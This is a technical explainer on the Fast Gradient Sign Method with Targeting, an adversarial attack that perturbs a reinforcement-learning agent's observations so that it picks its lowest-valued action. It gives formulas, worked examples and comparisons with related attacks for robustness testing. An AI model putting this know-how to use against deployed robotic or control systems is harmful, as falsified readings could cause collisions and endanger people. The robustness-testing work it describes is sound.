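# Fast Gradient Sign Method with Targeting (FGST): an approximate adversary for testing reinforcement learning policies

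## What does an attack on an agent's observations try to achieve?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method with Targeting (FGST) tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. It makes a small, calculated change to the numbers an agent receives about its surroundings, so that the agent becomes more likely to take the action its own estimates rate lowest. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) named the attack in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and used it to measure how much false readings degrade the performance of a simulated collision-avoidance robot, with and without their own defence. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) used it for the same purpose in a longer version of the work, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers credit the underlying technique to Kurakin, Goodfellow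 and Bengio, who had worked on image classifiers, and present FGST as an approximation to a stronger adversary that is easy to define but takes a lot of computation.

### The agent and its estimates

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action based on its current situation, called its state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

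The robot in the 2019 paper must reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. It drives at a constant 1 metre per second, and at each step it chooses one of 11 heading changes between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. The robot observes a short list of numbers instead of camera images. They give the pedestrian's position and motion, the sizes of the robot and the pedestrian, and the goal's position.

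Almost every step pays nothing, so the robot cannot judge a turn by the reward that follows at once. It needs an estimate of what the turn is worth in the long run, and the Q-value supplies one. The Q-value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the total reward to expect from taking *a* now and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], starting in state s with action a

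Here E is the average over everything that may happen next, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal 50 steps from now is worth about 0.61.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to estimate these values. The training method, deep Q-learning, goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which applied it to the raw screens of video games. The network takes in the state and returns one number per available action; for a game with six actions, as the textbook code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates, it returns six Q-values. Outside training, the agent takes the action with the largest value. This undefended rule is the nominal policy:

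a_nom = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

Everett and colleagues use "Q-values" to mean the network's estimates of the true Q-values. The network can be wrong about an action's value, and any error also affects an attack that relies on its estimates.

Q-values also let an attacker rank an agent's mistakes by how bad they are. Researchers typically count all of an image classifier's wrong labels as equally bad, but a robot's wrong turn changes where the robot is at the next step, and some wrong turns are far worse than others. Everett and colleagues argue that the Q-value captures both facts in a single number. The nominally worst action in the true state s₀ is the one with the lowest Q-value, argmin over a of Q(s₀, a). It is called "nominally" worst because the Q-values come from the agent's own network.

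### What the attacker may touch

Lütjens and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a pedestrian stands directly between a robot and its goal. If someone shifts the pedestrian's reported position slightly to the side, the robot steers as though the space ahead were free and hits the pedestrian, who has not moved.

An attack on an agent's observations changes only what the agent sees. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setup. The agent receives ν(s) instead of the true state s, where ν is the adversary's rule for falsifying states. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. The attacker cannot directly change the true state, the reward or the network's weights, which are fixed after training. The paper also assumes a memoryless attacker,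 whose falsification depends only on the current state. FGST fits this assumption because it needs only the current state and the network.

Other attacks change the environment instead of the observations. Everett and colleagues mention attacks that change the friction or centre of gravity in a simulator, apply disturbing forces, or add a second agent to compete with the first. Attacks on observations are among the most extensively studied, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

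Lütjens and colleagues note that a robot's sensor readings may travel over an insecure messaging framework, such as ROS (the Robot Operating System), which could let an attacker alter them. Observations can also be wrong without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose GPS position is slightly off and which therefore plans a route into a wall. The adversary can then be seen as a way to find the worst error a sensor could make within its tolerance, so the test is worth running even where nobody has a motive to interfere.

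Random noise is a poor substitute for such a search because random changes to many inputs tend to cancel out in the network's output, while chosen changes add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) studied this effect in images. Adversarial examples are inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a network to give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that the effect carries over to agents. When a DQN played Pong, changes to the screen so small that they would disappear if the picture were stored in the usual 8-bit format still made the paddle miss the ball.

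FGST assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must work through a substitute. When Huang and colleagues had such an attacker compute the changes on a separately trained policy for the same game, the attack was weaker but still damaging in most games. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying per controller, plus a matching simulator. White-box access is unrealistic for many real intruders, but developers testing their own policies already have the weights. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) also assumes white-box access when attacking networks that predict how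 an environment will respond to actions. The attacker may change the observation up to a fixed limit but cannot change the true state.

The attacker in the 2019 and 2020 papers also assumes that the agent follows the nominal policy, choosing the action with the highest Q-value at the observation it receives. A plain DQN does this, but an agent using Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL (CARRL), the defence both papers propose, instead chooses the action with the highest guaranteed lower bound on its value.

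### How far the observation may move

An attacker who could report anything would make the problem trivial, as Zhang and colleagues remark, so every threat model of this kind includes a limit. They restrict the attacker to a set of neighbouring states, for instance those within the known error of a sensor, so that the observation stays meaningful even though it is inaccurate. FGST uses a particular set, the L-infinity ball, which in spite of its name is a box:

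B(s₀, ε) = { s : |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every component i }

The attacker can change each component of an observation by up to that component's own limit, so the possible observations form a box around the true one, or a rectangle if there are two components. These limits, written ε_adv, are the attack size. Because they are separate, the attacker can change every component by its full limit at once. One attack size in the 2019 tests was 0.23 metres for each coordinate of the pedestrian's position, so at a corner of the box the reported pedestrian is about 0.33 metres from the real one. Lütjens and colleagues chose this shape because a position reading could fall anywhere in a two-dimensional box around the true position.

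Everett and colleagues make the limit ε a list with one entry per input. A single limit is enough for images, since every pixel uses the same brightness scale, but a robot's inputs are positions in metres, angles in radians and speeds in metres per second. Some inputs are also more accurate than others. For example, a robot's own goal may be known exactly, but a pedestrian's position only roughly.

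A limit of zero means that the attacker cannot change that input at all, or equivalently that the agent knows it without error. The general definition divides each deviation by its limit and requires the result to be at most 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the limit is instead made to shrink towards zero from above. The quotient then grows without bound for any nonzero deviation, so only a deviation of exactly zero is allowed. In the collision tests, every limit in the list is zero except the two for the pedestrian's x and y position, so the attacker cannot falsify the pedestrian's velocity or the robot's goal.

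In the second task of their 2020 paper, Everett and colleagues applied the same limit to all four inputs of cartpole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The inputs are the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which the angle changes. In one test the limit was 0.075, which is 7.5 centimetres for the position, measured in metres, and about 4.3 degrees for the angle, measured in radians. The game ends once the pole leans more than 12 degrees. The severity of the attack is probably quite different for the two inputs. Attack sizes do not carry over between tasks either. Fan and colleagues, who apply the limit to the raw sensor values, used limits from 0.05 to 0.20 on most of their simulated robots and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator.

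### The exact adversary

Within the box, which observation should the attacker choose? Everett and colleagues call an observation worst possible if it leads the agent to take the nominally worst action:

s_adv ∈ { s in B(s₀, ε_adv) : argmax over a of Q(s, a) = argmin over a of Q(s₀, a) }

The left side of the equation is the action the robot will choose given the false observation it receives. The right side is the action with the lowest value at the true state, because that is where the action takes effect. The exact adversary is an attacker that finds an observation satisfying the equation whenever the box contains one.

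This example illustrates the condition with invented numbers. The robot can choose from only three headings, and we compare the pedestrian's true position, straight ahead, with two false reports.

| | True position | Reported to the right | Reported to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of bearing left | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Q-value of driving straight on | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Q-value of bearing right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
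| Action the robot takes | bear left | straight on | bear right |

Driving straight on is the nominally worst action, with a value of 0.20 at the pedestrian's true position. A report that puts the pedestrian to the right makes the robot choose this action, so it satisfies the definition. A report that puts the pedestrian to the left makes the robot switch from an action with value 0.90 to one with value 0.60. This does not satisfy the definition, because the new action is only the second-worst.

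Many observations may satisfy the condition, and any of them will do. There may also be none, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge. If the limits are all zero, the box contains only the true state, where the best action is not also the worst unless all the values are equal. As the limits grow, each box contains the smaller ones, so an observation that works stays available. For a given state, either the exact adversary has nothing to choose from below some threshold, or no attack size works. For example, there is likely to be no such observation at any attack size when a pedestrian is far from the robot's path. FGST returns a false observation whether or not one that satisfies the condition exists.

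### From a target action to a gradient

Searching the box for an observation that meets the definition takes a lot of computation, and the definition doesn't show where to look. As the observation changes slightly, the action with the highest value stays the same, then switches abruptly, so its rate of change is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked DQNs. Their solution, which FGST also uses, is to replace the abrupt choice with a smooth one when computing the attack, while the agent still chooses the action with the highest value.

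The smooth version is the softmax, which turns a list of values into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ)

At the true position in the table, the shares are 0.45 for bearing left, 0.22 for driving straight on and 0.33 for bearing right. The attacker wants a share of 1 for the nominally worst action and 0 for the others, and a loss measures how far the actual shares are from this target. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which here equals the negative logarithm of the target action's share. For driving straight on, it is 1.51 at the true position, 1.20 when the robot receives an observation of a pedestrian on the left, and 0.96 when it receives one of a pedestrian on the right. The loss therefore reflects partial success, which the exact definition ignores.

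Unlike the choice of action, this loss responds to small changes in the observation. Its gradient is a list with one number per input, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that input increases. If the entry for the pedestrian's sideways position were −2 per metre, reporting the pedestrian one centimetre further along that axis would lower the loss by about 0.02. Training a network uses the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the inputs. Backpropagation computes both efficiently, and Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method relies on this.

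## How does the method compute the false observation?

At each time step the attacker takes the true state, runs the agent's network on it once, and works back from the output to a false reading for each input. The agent then acts on the false reading. Everett and colleagues write the whole calculation in four lines, with *d* for the number of actions:

y_adv = [1 for the action with the lowest Q(s₀, a), 0 for every other action]

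Q_nom = [Q(s₀, a) for each of the d actions]

y_nom = softmax(Q_nom)

ŝ_adv = s₀ − ε_adv ⊙ sign(∇ₛ L(y_adv, y_nom))

The first line sets the target y_adv, a one-hot vector with a 1 for the nominally worst action and 0 for every other action. For the robot with three headings, where driving straight has the lowest value, y_adv is (0, 1, 0). The next two lines turn the Q-values into softmax shares. L is the cross-entropy, and the zeros in y_adv remove every term except the target's.

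The last line computes the false observation. ∇ₛ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so each input moves by its own limit. The minus sign makes the loss fall. Suppose the limit is 0.23 metres for each of the pedestrian's coordinates, and the gradient is −2 per metre for x and 0.5 per metre for y. The attacker then shifts the pedestrian's reported position by +0.23 metres in x and −0.23 metres in y. The hat on ŝ_adv distinguishes this observation from the one an exact adversary would choose.

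Apart from the symbols and the separate limits, this is the one-step target class method that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio define for images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They call its output a candidate adversarial image because the calculation doesn't guarantee that the network will get the image wrong. FGST's false observation is also only a candidate, since it may not mislead the policy.

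### Reading the two papers' notation

Read literally, the last line would give no attack at all. Everett and colleagues define both y_adv and y_nom at the true state s₀, which makes the loss a fixed number, and the gradient of a fixed number is zero. Their text resolves this by taking the loss with respect to the "proposed observation" s. So y_nom has to vary with s, and the attacker evaluates the gradient at the point where s equals s₀. With Qᵢ(s) short for Q(s, aᵢ), and *t* for the nominally worst action, the loss is

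L(s) = −log pₜ(s), where pₜ(s) = exp(Qₜ(s)) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ(s))

The target *t* does not vary with s. It remains the worst action at the true state.

In the 2019 paper, Lütjens and colleagues define y_nom as the raw Q-values, without a softmax. They also call their loss a "softmax-cross-entropy", which suggests that the loss includes the softmax. If so, the two papers describe the same calculation. The standard cross-entropy functions in common machine-learning libraries take raw values and apply the softmax internally, so a programmer who follows the 2020 formulas and passes in softmax outputs would apply it twice. The 2019 formula also multiplies by ε_adv without the entry-by-entry symbol, although Lütjens and colleagues give each input its own limit elsewhere in the paper.

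### Why the step uses only signs

The loss is a complicated function of the observation, and finding its lowest point in the box is hard. FGST replaces the loss with its first-order approximation, a linear function with the same value and the same slopes at the true state. If δ is the change to the observation and g is the gradient at s₀, then

L(s₀ + δ) ≈ L(s₀) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as small as possible, with each δᵢ between −εᵢ and εᵢ. L(s₀) does not depend on δ, and each of the other terms contains only one component of it. Since every component also has its own limit, the attacker can choose them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is the most negative change allowed, −εᵢ. Where gᵢ is negative, it is +εᵢ. Both cases fit one formula:

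δᵢ = −εᵢ · sign(gᵢ), which changes the approximate loss by −εᵢ|gᵢ|

This is the last line of FGST. Under the linear approximation, the loss falls by the sum of εᵢ|gᵢ| over all inputs, the largest decrease possible within the box. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the sign rule for images by the same linearisation.

The sign rule depends on the limit being a box. Huang and colleagues worked out the best step for two other limits. If the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change, the step is proportional to the gradient, so inputs with steeper slopes change more. If it applies to the sum of the sizes of the changes, the attacker puts the whole change into the few inputs with the steepest slopes. Unlike the sign rule, both rules compare slopes across inputs, so an attacker on a robot would first have to put metres and radians on a common scale.

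Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign rule is exact for logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and a linear score. It can also be exact for an agent with two actions, such as the one in cartpole. The loss is then log(1 + exp(Q_best − Q_worst)), which falls whenever the gap between the two Q-values narrows. Everett and colleagues use networks of rectified linear units, whose outputs are linear within each of many regions of the input space. If the whole box lies inside one region, the gap is a linear function of the observation, and FGST finds the point in the box where it is smallest. If the agent still takes its preferred action there, it does so everywhere in the box. This guarantee does not hold when there are more actions or the box spans several regions.

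CARRL, the defence by Everett and colleagues, uses the same minimisation to find a lower bound on an action's value. It constructs a linear function that never exceeds the network's output within the box, then minimises it. The minimum is the function's value at the centre minus the sum of each εᵢ times the size of the corresponding slope. CARRL's linear function is a guaranteed bound, while FGST's is an estimate that can be too high or too low.

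### What the gradient measures

The gradient of the loss is a combination of the gradients of the Q-values, and its form shows what the attack pushes towards. The logarithm of the softmax splits into two parts:

L(s) = −Qₜ(s) + log Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ(s))

Differentiating the second part gives each action's Q-gradient, multiplied by exp(Qⱼ) and divided by the sum of all the exponentials. That factor is the action's softmax share, so

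∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Qⱼ − ∇Qₜ

The gradient is the softmax-weighted average of all the actions' Q-gradients, minus the worst action's Q-gradient. Moving against it raises the worst action's value relative to the weighted average of all the actions' values, with the weights fixed at their true-state values. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) contains the same derivation of the gradient for image classifiers.

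The shares add up to 1, so the formula can also be written as Σⱼ pⱼ(∇Qⱼ − ∇Qₜ). Each action other than the target then contributes the difference between its gradient and the target's, weighted by its share. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) uses this form to explain why the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes in targeted attacks on images once the target class is well ahead. The target's share is then close to 1, and the other weights are close to 0. FGST avoids this problem because it computes its only gradient at the true state, where the target has the lowest Q-value and therefore a share of at most 1/d. The other actions have a combined weight of at least 1/2 in cartpole, which has two actions, and at least 10/11 in the collision task, which has 11 headings.

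### An example with three actions

The following numbers are invented and simple enough to check by hand. An agent observes two inputs, s₁ and s₂, and chooses among three actions. Its network computes

Q₁ = 1 + s₂

Q₂ = 0.6 − 2s₂

Q₃ = 0.5 + 2s₁

The true state is (0, 0), and the attacker may change each input by up to ε. At the true state, the Q-values of actions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent would take action 1. Action 3 is nominally the worst, so y_adv is (0, 0, 1). The softmax of the Q-values is about (0.44, 0.29, 0.27).

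The Q-gradients are (0, 1) for action 1, (0, −2) for action 2 and (2, 0) for action 3. Their weighted average is about (0.53, −0.15). Subtracting (2, 0), the gradient of action 3, gives the gradient of the loss:

∇L ≈ (−1.47, −0.15)

Both entries are negative, so both signs are −1. The attacker subtracts ε times −1 from each input, which gives the false observation (ε, ε). The table gives the results for three attack sizes.

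| | No attack | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False observation | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Q₁ | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Q₂ | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Q₃ | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Loss | 1.32 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Loss predicted by the linear approximation | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Action the agent takes | 1 | 1 | tie of 1 and 3 | 3 |

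At ε = 0.6 the attack succeeds, and the agent takes the action it rates worst at the true state. At ε = 0.3 it fails because action 1 still has the highest Q-value, although the loss has fallen and action 3 has gained a larger share. The switch comes at ε = 0.5, where the two Q-values, 1 + ε and 0.5 + 2ε, are equal.

The failure at 0.3 comes from s₂. Q₃ does not depend on s₂, so changing s₂ can only help action 3 by changing the values of the other two actions. Raising s₂ increases Q₁ and decreases Q₂ by twice as much. When the two changes are weighted by the actions' shares, the decrease in Q₂ slightly outweighs the increase in Q₁, which produces the small entry of −0.15. But the agent was never going to choose action 2, so raising s₂ works against the attacker by increasing Q₁, the value that Q₃ has to exceed.

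The sign function makes this worse because it turns −0.15 and −1.47 into steps of equal size. With s₁ at 0.3, the loss is lowest at an s₂ of about 0.10, but the full step moves s₂ to 0.3. A step proportional to the gradient would have moved s₂ much less, but it would have gone outside the box. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the fast gradient sign formula without its sign function, presumably by mistake. Someone who copied that formula, with a minus sign for the targeted attack, would report (0.44, 0.04) at ε = 0.3, and the first entry is well outside the limit.

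### Raising a share or raising a value

Lütjens and colleagues describe the false observation as the one that "maximizes the Q-value" of the nominally worst action, but their formula does something else. In the example, Q₃ depends only on s₁, so an attacker who maximised it would set s₁ to ε and could leave s₂ unchanged. At ε = 0.3 the false observation would be (0.3, 0), with Q-values of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.1. The agent would take action 3, so this attack would succeed where the formula's attack fails.

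Raising the worse action's value can also fail where raising its share works. Take an agent with one input and two actions, whose values are 1 + 3s and 0.5 + s, and whose true state is s = 0. Maximising the worse action's value means raising s, but this raises the better action's value three times as fast, so the agent never switches. FGST uses the difference between the two slopes and lowers s. Both values fall, the better one faster, and the agent switches once ε exceeds 0.25. Something similar could easily happen to a robot, since a false reading that made the whole situation look safer would raise the value of every heading. The nominal policy compares values with each other, so the share is the more sensible quantity to raise, even though it misled the attacker in the example with three actions.

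### The scale of the Q-values

The softmax makes the false observation depend on the scale of the rewards, which does not affect the agent's own decisions. If the designer of the three-action agent doubles every reward, every Q-value doubles and the agent behaves as before, since the order of the values is the same. But the shares become 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, and the gradient of the loss becomes (−3.19, 0.11). Its second entry is now positive, so the false observation is (ε, −ε). At that observation, the values in the original units are 1 − ε for action 1, 0.6 + 2ε for action 2 and 0.5 + 2ε for action 3. The agent switches to action 2 past an ε of about 0.13, but action 3 stays 0.1 behind action 2 at every attack size, so FGST never succeeds.

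Larger values concentrate the softmax on the best action. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes the limit, in which the softmax selects only the highest value and the gradient compares the target with the best action alone. With small values, the gradient compares the target with nearly a plain average of all the actions. Accidentally applying the softmax twice also flattens the weights. In the example, this gives a gradient of about (−0.41, −0.02), which happens to have the same signs as the correct one.

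The scale of the Q-values in the softmax makes no difference in cartpole, which has two actions. The gradient there is a positive share times the difference of the two Q-gradients, so its signs depend only on that difference. The scale can matter in the collision task, which has 11 actions and rewards that keep accurate Q-values between −0.25 and 1. With values in that range, the best action's share is at most about 0.26, and the other ten split the rest. FGST therefore raises the worst heading's value relative to a broad average of headings, while the agent compares it with the single best one. Huang and colleagues state that they use a softmax temperature of 1, which leaves the Q-values unscaled, and the 2020 formulas do the same. A tester could easily try several scales and keep whichever false observation works. Each scale would need another backward pass, plus a forward pass to check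 the result.

### Corners, zeros and valid inputs

Both FGST papers describe the false observation as a point on the box's perimeter. When every entry of the gradient is nonzero, every input moves by its full limit, and the result is a corner. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) likewise notes that the untargeted method has to use its whole budget. A box with n adjustable inputs has 2ⁿ corners, and FGST picks one without trying the others. The box has two adjustable inputs and four corners in the collision task, and four inputs and 16 corners in cartpole. The Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the number of corners has about 8,500 digits. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) notes that this exponential growth makes checking every corner intractable.

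The formula needs no special case for a limit of zero, because the attacker multiplies the sign by zero and the input keeps its true value.

A gradient entry of exactly zero also leaves its input unchanged, because the sign of zero is zero. The false observation is then on an edge or face of the box instead of at a corner. If the gradient is zero for every input the attacker may change, the formula returns the true state. This could happen where a rectified linear network is flat, since a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back. Exact zeros are probably rare in a small network with a few physical inputs. A more likely problem is that rounding turns an entry that should be zero into a tiny number, which the sign function then turns into a full-size step in an arbitrary direction.

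Neither FGST paper limits the false observation to readings that make physical sense. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) keeps every altered pixel between 0 and 255, and the cleverhans library offers the same kind of clipping as an option. The omission could matter in cartpole. If the pole leans at 10 degrees and the attacker adds 4.3, the agent receives a reading of 14.3 degrees, although the game ends at 12. The network has probably learned little about such readings, and a simple range check would catch them. Clipping the reading to 12 degrees would fix this. The sign rule's derivation would still hold, because clipping only shrinks the box of allowed changes, and the best change to each input is still the largest one allowed in the right direction.

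### What the calculation costs

FGST needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network per time step. The forward pass at the true state gives the Q-values, which the attacker uses to find the target and the shares. The backward pass gives the gradient with respect to every input at once. The signs, the multiplication and the subtraction take almost no time. In Kurakin and colleagues' terms for image attacks, FGST is a one-step method because it computes a single gradient, whereas an iterative method computes a new one after each small move.

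Everett and colleagues measured a forward pass at 0.30 milliseconds in the collision task and 0.24 milliseconds in cartpole, on one desktop processor. They did not time the attack, but a backward pass usually takes one to a few times as long as a forward pass. Their cartpole results use 200 random starting conditions with at most 200 steps each, or at most 40,000 steps for each setting of the attack and defence. The attacker's forward passes for 40,000 steps would take about ten seconds. The attacker calculates the false observation from scratch at every step, without using earlier steps or predictions of later ones.

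## What does aiming at the worst action change?

The fast gradient sign method originally had no target. An attacker increased the network's loss on the right answer and accepted any wrong answer that resulted. With FGST, the attacker takes the same kind of step but chooses the wrong answer in advance. Researchers working on images made this change first, and their reasons only partly apply to agents that choose actions.

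### From any mistake to a chosen one

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the untargeted step in 2014 from the idea that neural networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by εmn, so even tiny changes can add up to a large shift when there are many inputs. They counted the attack as a success if the network chose any wrong digit. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range succeeded on 99.9% of test images against a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and on 89.4% against a stronger network.

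Counting any misclassification as a success is reasonable for ten digits, but the ImageNet photo collection has far more classes, and many of them look alike. In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", Kurakin and colleagues found the resulting errors uninteresting, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. They instead pushed each image towards the class that the network rated least likely, which could make it mistake a dog for an airplane. Lütjens and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both cite this paper for FGST, although its targeted attack takes many small steps. The one-step version is in the same group's "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale".

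Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks that target the least likely class on an image classifier that labelled 78.4% of clean images correctly. One step towards that class, with changes of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, reduced accuracy to 29.5%. Many small steps reduced it to 0.7%. These figures count every wrong label, so they don't show how often the network chose the target class. After a single step, it probably often chose a class that was neither correct nor the target.

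The same experiments gave another reason to use a target. A network trained on untargeted one-step images built from the true labels scored 87.0% on attacked images but only 76.6% on clean ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the true label from the attacker's changes, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The effect disappeared when the attack targeted the least likely class. In training, a randomly chosen target worked about as well as the least likely one.

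A policy trained on FGST observations might learn to infer the best action from the perturbation, a problem similar to label leaking, although an agent has no true label. This could happen when there are only two actions, because the worst one then identifies the best one.

### Untargeted attacks on game-playing agents

Huang and colleagues brought the untargeted step to reinforcement learning in 2017. Reinforcement learning provides no labels for correct actions, so they assumed that the policy performs well and treated its preferred action as correct. Their attack raises the cross-entropy loss for that action, which lowers its softmax probability.

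The experiments used agents trained on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. Each combination of game and algorithm had five policies trained from different random starts, and the experiments kept at most three that came within 80% of the best score. Every result is an average over ten games. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN policies were more vulnerable than the other two kinds, especially to the sign step on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The black-box version of the attack was weakest when the substitute policy came from a different training algorithm.

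An attack can push an agent off its preferred action without lowering its score. Everett and colleagues note that four of the six actions in Pong have no effect. If keeping the paddle still is best, an attack that moves the agent from one of these actions to another leaves the game unchanged. Scores still fell steeply, so in these games the untargeted step must have led to harmful actions often enough, though nothing in the loss ensures that it will.

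### Defining an attack by the worst action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial attack as any change to the observation that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value in its current state. This is the idea behind FGST, which was named two years later. Neither FGST paper cites the 2017 paper.

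Their theorem gives the loss that such an attacker should minimise. Let π_i be the softmax share of action i, and let p be a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst action w. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

J(s) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log πᵢ(s) = −log π_w(s)

The proof is that the logarithm is an increasing function, so the observation with the smallest J gives the worst action the highest probability. Pattanaik and colleagues add that Huang and colleagues' loss minimises the probability of the best action, which does not necessarily raise that of the worst.

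The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the word "optimal" in the theorem suggests. It describes the observation with the lowest loss among all those the attacker may choose, and one gradient step may not reach it. In the three-action example of the previous section, FGST overshot the minimum in the second input and the attack failed.

An attacker who did find the minimum could still fail against a DQN. Suppose only two false observations are available, and action 3 is the worst:

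| Softmax share of | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation A | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Observation B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The theorem selects A, where action 3 has the larger share. But a DQN takes the action with the highest value, which is action 1 at A and action 3 at B. The definition has the same weakness, since it counts A as an attack even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The theorem fits agents that draw their actions at random according to the shares, such as TRPO and A3C policies, because a larger share for the worst action makes them take it more often. A DQN is certain to take the worst action only if that action's share exceeds one half, which means the attacker has brought the loss below log 2, about 0.69.

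### Sampling and checking

Pattanaik and colleagues seem to have noticed the difficulty, because they did not rely on the loss alone. Their attack tries many steps and checks each one. They criticise Huang and colleagues for producing false observations without knowing whether they work, and the same objection applies to FGST.

| | FGST | Pattanaik and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy for the worst action | The same |
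| Direction | Sign of each gradient entry | The gradient, scaled to length 1 |
| Size of step | Full limit in every input | Many random lengths |
| Check | None | Keep the step whose resulting action has the lowest value at the true state |

If no step leads to the worst action but one leads to the second-worst, the attacker keeps that one. The attack was designed for double DQN, a variant that keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the network to correct inflated values. The agent's main network picks the action, and the copy supplies the gradient and rates the result. The printed algorithm takes the attack size as an input but never uses it. Presumably, the attack size should multiply the random lengths.

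Pattanaik and colleagues rescale every state to lie between 0 and 1 so that the inputs share a common scale. Their limit is also tighter than FGST's for the same ε. FGST can change each input by up to ε, so in cartpole, which has four inputs, it can move the state a straight-line distance of 2ε, while their longest step would be ε. Every step within their limit is therefore also within FGST's, so a tester who uses FGST's limit could also use their steps.

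In the three-action example, this attack would do better than FGST. The scaled direction is about (0.99, 0.10), and the agent switches to action 3 once the step is longer than about 0.26, whereas FGST needs a limit above 0.5. The attack needs one forward pass for each step length it tries. Pattanaik and colleagues drew 200 samples when they used it in training. Everett and colleagues measured 0.24 milliseconds for a forward pass in cartpole, so 200 passes in sequence would take about 48 milliseconds per time step.

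### With two actions, the target makes no difference

In an agent with two actions, the attacker who pushes down the best action necessarily raises the worst. Let *b* be the best action and *t* the worst. The gradient formula from the previous section, applied to each loss, gives

untargeted: ∇L_b = p_t (∇Q_t − ∇Q_b)

targeted: ∇L_t = p_b (∇Q_b − ∇Q_t)

The untargeted attacker adds the sign of the upper gradient, and FGST subtracts the sign of the lower one. Both shares are positive, so both attackers take the step ε ⊙ sign(∇Q_t − ∇Q_b) and report the same false observation. Apart from rounding, an untargeted step would have given Everett and colleagues all the same cartpole results as FGST.

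Pattanaik and colleagues attacked double DQN agents on cartpole and on mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their gradient attack reduced the reward most, followed by random sampling, which tries several random changes and keeps the one that leads to the lowest-rated action. Both did more damage than Huang and colleagues' attack and a version of Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack that followed the gradient for as many steps as the other attacks took samples.

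The two attacks that check the resulting action thus beat the two that don't, even though one of the losing attacks used the targeted loss. In cartpole, the targeted and untargeted losses have gradients in the same direction if the attacker computes both from the same network, so the choice of loss could not explain the advantage over Huang and colleagues' attack there. In mountain car, whose standard version has three actions, the loss may have mattered, but the comparison changed the loss and the check together. A fair test of the target would change only the loss and keep the step rule and the check fixed.

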